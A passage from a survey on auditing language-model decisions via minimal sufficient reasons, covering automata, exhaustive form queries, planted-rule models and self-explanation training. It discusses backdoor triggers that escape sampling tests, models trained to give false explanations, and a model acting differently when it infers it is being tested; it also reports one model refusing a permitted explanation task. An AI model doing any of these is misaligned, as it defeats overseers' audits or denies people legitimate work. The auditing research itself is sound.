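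Even a proved circuit is not enough to identify a shortcut, because someone still has to find out what its parts respond to. A proved circuit would be more useful to an auditor who has already found the parts that respond to a suspect feature. If a circuit that excludes those parts has patching robustness, and δ is too small to change the decision, then the decision on that example does not depend on the activity of those parts, though other parts may still carry the same information.

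### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler object that existing tools can analyse. The automaton has a fixed number of states and keeps one number for each. Each token has a table of weights that updates these numbers, and a final sum gives the output.

To build one, they use a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the model's output for the combined text. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the text contains the word "ruler" and 0 otherwise. All beginnings with the word have the same row, and all beginnings without it share another:

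| | Ending without "ruler" | Ending with "ruler" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning without "ruler" | 0 | 1 |
| Beginning with "ruler" | 1 | 1 |

Two states are therefore enough. In general, the automaton needs as many states as the rank of the table, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. If the rank is too large, the method keeps only the strongest patterns, so the automaton is an approximation.

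*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* shows that solvers can already compute minimal sufficient reasons for ordinary finite automata. A reason for the automaton's decision also holds for the language model if, on every permitted text, their outputs differ by at most some amount e and the automaton's output is more than e away from the decision threshold.

The difficulty is proving such a bound. Agarwal and colleagues' construction covers one-layer transformers, and they have not run it on a real one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings of up to two tokens and as many endings, so the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells.

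They also describe a statistical test that compares an automaton with texts sampled from a model. For texts of up to ten tokens, their formula requires around 10⁴⁵ samples. The test limits only the total difference in probability between the automaton and the model. If this is at most 1%, the model could still behave quite differently from the automaton on a backdoor trigger that appears in one text in a million. A proof about the automaton would then not cover the backdoor, which is the rule the auditor most needs to find.

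### When the shortcut is a meaning

A ruler in a photograph occupies particular pixels, but a language model may respond to a feature that isn't tied to particular words. Suppose a model rejects a job application whenever anything in it suggests that the applicant is a woman. One application contains a woman's first name, the word "she" in a reference, and membership of a women's football club. Each is a minimal sufficient reason on its own, so changing only one leaves the decision the same. An auditor who receives the football club as the reason may conclude that the model rejects applicants for their interest in football.

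If the model instead weighs many weak cues, such as tone and choice of words, a reason may contain most of the text. A reason also depends on which replacements are permitted. A box around each word's vector excludes texts that reorder a sentence or express it in a different number of words, so a proof over such boxes gives little information about a property that survives rewording.

An auditor who suspects that a model uses gender can treat gender as a single feature by writing two versions of each application that differ in every gender cue at once. If the model's decision changes and the versions differ in nothing else, the pair proves that the decision depends on those cues. If the decision stays the same, the model may still react to a cue that the auditor overlooked.

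Proofs about internal parts could, in principle, cover overlooked cues too. If every cue affects the decision only through a few known components, a verifier could vary those components over all the values they can reach and check whether the decision changes. The auditor would first have to show that no other route through the network carries the same information. An automaton does not make overlooked cues easier to find, because its states are unlabeled, and an approximate automaton may merge texts that differ only in such a cue.

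## Can reasons for a language model's decisions be found by querying it?

Even without a proof about the network, an auditor can run the model and look at its answers. This works best if the input is a form with a few named fields, such as age, income and postcode, inserted into a fixed text. The auditor holds some fields constant, changes the others, and looks for a minimal set of fields that, when held constant, kept the decision the same in every test. The result is weaker than a minimal sufficient reason unless the tests cover every possible version of the form. But the method needs only the model's answers, so a larger network only increases the computation needed for each run.

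### Forms small enough to test completely

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran seven language models on every version of three short forms. One form gave a person's age and level of education, and the model had to say whether the person earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 versions. The other two forms had four fields each. The one about house prices had 1,600 versions, and the one about heart disease had 1,936.

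Mayne and colleagues used the answers for a different purpose, but a complete table like this is enough to compute minimal sufficient reasons. For a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, education alone is sufficient if the model gives the same answer for that degree at all 80 ages, and age alone is sufficient if it gives the same answer at age 40 for all 24 levels of education. The deletion algorithm needs no further runs of the model because each check looks up answers in the table. The same table yields the reasons for all 1,920 decisions.

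The number of versions limits this approach. An input with ten yes/no fields has 1,024 versions, which take about ten seconds to test at 100 runs per second. Testing every version takes about three hours with twenty fields and about four months with thirty.

The resulting reason is exact, but only for this form, this wording and these permitted values. It also holds only if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. To test the effect of wording, Mayne and colleagues had another model write 50 versions of the income question. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, gave stable answers except in a narrow band around the boundary between "yes" and "no". In that band, a field could belong to the reason under one wording but not under another. An auditor can account for this by treating the wording as an extra field, which raises the number of runs from 1,920 to 96,000. This would still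 miss a shortcut based on something the form leaves out, such as the tone of a cover letter.

### Larger forms and free text

For a larger form, an auditor can run the deletion algorithm with random tests in place of a verifier. The algorithm frees a field if, say, 1,000 random changes to the free fields never change the decision. Each field it keeps has a counterexample that anyone can reproduce. But the final set may be too small, because the tests can miss a counterexample and free a field that matters. They would almost certainly miss a backdoor trigger that needs 20 specific values.

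*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) proves what a limited number of queries can guarantee. Ruling out every counterexample can require running the model on every matching input, so the paper's algorithm tolerates an error rate ε. It starts with no features fixed and repeatedly fixes the one that makes the output most stable under random changes.

The guarantee applies to yes/no features and uniformly random inputs, and the algorithm may fail on a share δ of those inputs. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε, 1/δ and the average size of the smallest sufficient reasons. This is consistent with the earlier hardness results because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and need not find the smallest set for any particular input. Anchors has no comparable guarantee. Blanc and colleagues point out that Anchors can return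 nearly all the features even when the smallest reasons contain two features on average.

Because the number of queries grows with 1/ε, rare triggers remain expensive to rule out.

For free text, which has no fixed fields, *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looks for a chosen number of tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original response. In its example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing only "doctor" or only "patient" changes little, because the model can infer one from the other. A method that removes one word at a time would therefore rate "his" as the most important word. Removing one feature at a time has the same problem with the ruler in photo 1.

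The program starts with the tokens that have the largest gradients. It then tries random swaps and keeps those that lower the probability further. The result resembles a contrastive reason, but it may not be minimal, and another set may have a larger effect. Chang and colleagues consider it impractical to try all combinations in a long prompt.

### Language models that explain an access policy

Language models can also do the querying themselves. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they find a minimal sufficient reason this way. The models had to explain an access policy, not another language model. The policy was a short program that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool.

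The policy, GlassGate, considers ten features of a request, such as the tool, the target domain and whether the content includes login credentials. Eight rules block requests, and the policy allows everything else. There are 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could evaluate the policy on all of them and list every minimal sufficient reason for every decision.

In one example, an agent tries to email credentials to a public web domain, and the policy blocks the request. The only minimal sufficient reason consists of the tool, the domain and the credentials. Neither the request's destructive purpose nor the user's two earlier violations affect the decision, although both look suspicious.

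The explaining model saw the request, the decision and the possible values of each feature, but not the policy. It had 30 turns. In each turn, it could submit an altered request or ask whether a certain set of features was sufficient. Its final answer counted as exact if it was one of the minimal sufficient reasons. The table shows the share of exact answers on 120 requests, with and without an added instruction to remove any feature that the set did not need:

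| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 51% |

Sonnet's score mostly reflects formatting. On 55 of the 120 requests it wrote prose where the task required a structured reply, which counted as a failure. With the instruction, 94% of its valid answers were exact. A fourth model, Claude Opus 5, declined most requests, treating them as a security task. It was exact on all 21 it answered, but these were easier than average.

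The deletion algorithm is exact on every request and needs only ten sufficiency checks, so an auditor who can run these checks doesn't need a language model. Arunkumar and colleagues were studying what models can learn from a verifier that never makes mistakes.

An even simpler program skips the sufficiency check and changes one feature at a time. Trying every one-feature change takes 28 tests, and the program returns the features whose change reversed the decision. These are the features that occur in every minimal sufficient reason, so together they form a reason only if the decision has just one. The program was exact on 52% of 64 requests, close to the 48% of all possible requests that have only one reason under the policy. An auditor could run the same 28 tests on a language model that fills in the same form, but would miss shortcuts like the ruler in photo 1.

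The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 records of the deletion algorithm's runs. It gave exact answers for 92% of the 64 requests. Haiku with the added instruction reached 81% on the same requests, and the difference could be due to chance. When the small model was trained on only 148 of the algorithm's records, it gave exact answers 69% of the time, compared with 53% after training on 148 records from Claude models. The gap was larger in two repetitions of the training.

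The small trained model did much worse on three public policies it had not seen. Its answers were still sufficient 94% of the time, but only 48% were minimal. Haiku with the instruction was exact on all 47 requests it was tested on. The trained model still made ten checks on a policy with only three features, so it had apparently learned a routine for ten features rather than the general method. A model trained on public policies likewise reached 92% on those policies but only 28% on GlassGate.

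Rewarding the model for exact answers didn't solve the problem. The first reward gave too much credit for sufficient sets, so the model added unnecessary features. Its share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33% on a small set of requests. With a corrected reward, a model went from 53% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second run with the same settings ended at 6%.

The main obstacle to auditing a language model this way is the sufficiency check. Arunkumar and colleagues could provide it because they had the policy's answer to every possible request. For a language model with the same form, an auditor would first need to run the model on all 124,416 possible requests, and the deletion algorithm could then find the minimal sufficient reasons. If the form is too large for this, the auditor can only test altered requests, and the experiment does not measure how well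 language models find reasons without the check.

### Language models with a planted rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test on language models in which the correct answer is still known. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. The questions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request violates a safety policy. Each tree used one to four of ten fields, and each model had to follow its tree on more than 95% of test inputs.

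A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to explain their rule correctly, and the rest learned to give a false explanation based on entirely different fields. For instance, a model whose decisions depend on whether logging is off might give the user's access to tools as the reason.

An auditing program, itself built from two language models, saw ten random inputs with the target's answers. In most versions it also received the output of one interpretability tool. It had to state a rule and use it to predict the answers to 90 other inputs. The table shows the share of correct predictions:

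| Additional information | No explanation trained | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a refined gradient method. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activations into many features, each with a short description, and circuit tracing follows how such features influence the output. Reading the model's explanations worked at least as well as any tool when the explanations were correct. When they were false or absent, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

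Zhong and colleagues also analysed the scores the tools gave to the car form's yes/no fields, to see what the tools measure. Whether a field was in the hidden rule explained about 55% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 19% for plain gradients. For the other methods they analysed, including several based on sparse autoencoders, it explained at most 2.3%. Some of these scores depended mainly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. Separately, an AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the auditing program and found only modest improvements.

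Minimal sufficient reasons would suit this test because researchers can read the reasons for every decision off the planted tree and compare them with the reasons computed for the model. Testing the models trained to give false explanations would also show whether the method works when a model's own explanations are false. None of the 18 versions of the auditing program that Zhong and colleagues compared uses exact reasons. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reuses the car models, but no published study appears to have computed exact reasons for them.

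The full car form is too large to test exhaustively. Its five yes/no fields and five numerical fields allow about 16 trillion versions, mostly because the price can be any whole number from 5,000 to 100,000. If each numerical field is limited to four values, 32,768 versions remain. At 100 runs per second, testing them all takes under six minutes per model, or about 22 hours for all 240 car models. Testing this coarser form would not locate the thresholds precisely, but it should usually show which fields a model uses.

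To be fair, such an experiment would need to give every method the same number of answers, since the auditing program had only ten. When Zhong and colleagues allowed up to 50 answers, all the methods improved and the differences between them shrank. With 32,768 answers, an ordinary program for learning decision trees might recover the planted rule without computing any reasons. Computing exact reasons would not require assuming that the model follows a tree, so they could also reveal decisions where it departs from the planted rule.

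### Models trained to explain themselves

Testing every version of a form takes thousands of runs, whereas asking the model for its reasons takes one, but its answer can be unreliable. Mayne and colleagues asked each model for the smallest change to a form that would reverse its decision, then looked up the correct solution in their complete tables. The models, from 2024 and 2025, found it 14.9% of the time on average, and none exceeded 32% on any form. They usually suggested too small a change, which left the decision the same. When not asked for the smallest change, they usually suggested changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. For example, to push a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest value the form allowed in every field.

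Training can improve such reports. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o that had learned to choose a flat, loan or holiday using randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could report these weights accurately. Further training made their reports more accurate, even for decisions they had not learned in this way.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the effect of removing part of an input. They added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without it. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and to what. The hint is a suspect feature because the answer should depend on the question.

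The trained copy was completely right 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task, reached 58.1% when predicting Qwen's behaviour, and Qwen without this training reached 8.9%. Models may therefore have some access to their own workings that other models lack, although Qwen made little use of it without the training. It then predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, even though about half of the answers changed.

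For a single hint, the prediction has little practical value because running the model once without the hint always gives the correct answer. Predictions would be more useful for choosing which of many possible removals to test. Li and colleagues write that people must check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output a sufficient subset of the input words along with its prediction. The network gives each word a number between 0 and 1, and the words above 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network processes each text twice, the second time with all the words outside the subset replaced. The training penalises wrong predictions, changes in the predicted class on the second pass, and large subsets.

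They applied this to BERT, an earlier language model, with two kinds of replacement. One hides the other words behind BERT's mask symbol, and the other substitutes random words. The texts were IMDB film reviews and sentence pairs from SNLI, which the network must label as following, contradicting or neither. The table compares the trained networks with Anchors and with Carter and colleagues' backward selection, both applied to ordinary BERT models:

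| Texts | Method | Words in the subset | Same class with the rest masked | Same class with random words | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 22 |
| IMDB | Backward selection | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 15 |
| IMDB | Trained with masking | 29.0% | 98.1% | – | 0.001 |
| IMDB | Trained with random words | 49.7% | – | 95.7% | 0.001 |
| SNLI | Anchors | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% | 95 |
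| SNLI | Backward selection | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% | 23 |
| SNLI | Trained with masking | 39.0% | – | – | 0.001 |
| SNLI | Trained with random words | 53.7% | – | 95.4% | 0.001 |

The SNLI network trained with masking predicted the same class for 95.9% of texts when the other words were masked. Accuracy on the original task fell by less than one percentage point in all four cases, and training took about twice as much computation.

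On IMDB with masking, the trained network's main advantage over backward selection is speed, since backward selection finds smaller subsets that preserve the class about as often. On SNLI, the trained networks' subsets are far more reliable than those from backward selection, but also about three to four times as large.

These subsets are not minimal sufficient reasons. The percentages come from testing particular replacements, and nothing is proved about the others. The subsets may also contain words that aren't needed. If a subset contains half of a review, a director's name has a roughly even chance of being in it even if the name has no influence. The network might also learn to predict the class partly from which positions it leaves visible. Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets may have leaked the class in the same way. The explanation applies to the newly trained network, so the method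 cannot audit an existing model without changing it.

### Guarantees, cost and false reports

The methods differ in what they guarantee, what they cost and how far they depend on the model's honesty:

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Effect of a model that misreports its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every version of a form | Exact for that form | One run per version | None |
| Testing random versions | At best a low error rate | Grows as the permitted error shrinks | None |
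| Gradient attribution | None | Access to the weights | Little in the Pando tests |
| Training a model to output a subset | None | About twice the training | The subset may mislead until someone tests it |
| Training a model to predict removals | None | Training data from real removals | The prediction may mislead until someone tests it |

A false explanation can be easy to refute. Suppose a Pando model's explanation cites only fields that its rule does not use. An auditor can hold those fields constant and vary the rest at random. Since each planted rule gives each answer to at least 40% of inputs, each test has at least a 40% chance of producing the opposite answer. If the model follows its rule exactly, the chance that ten tests all fail to expose the false explanation is at most 0.6%. An almost complete explanation, such as one that omits only a rare trigger, is much harder to refute.

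Querying also fails if the model behaves differently during the test. In Pando's safety-policy form, one field states whether the system is under evaluation or in real use. A complete table would reveal a rule that depends on this field. But if a model receives thousands of nearly identical forms and infers from them that it is being tested, even a complete table contains only the answers it gives during tests.
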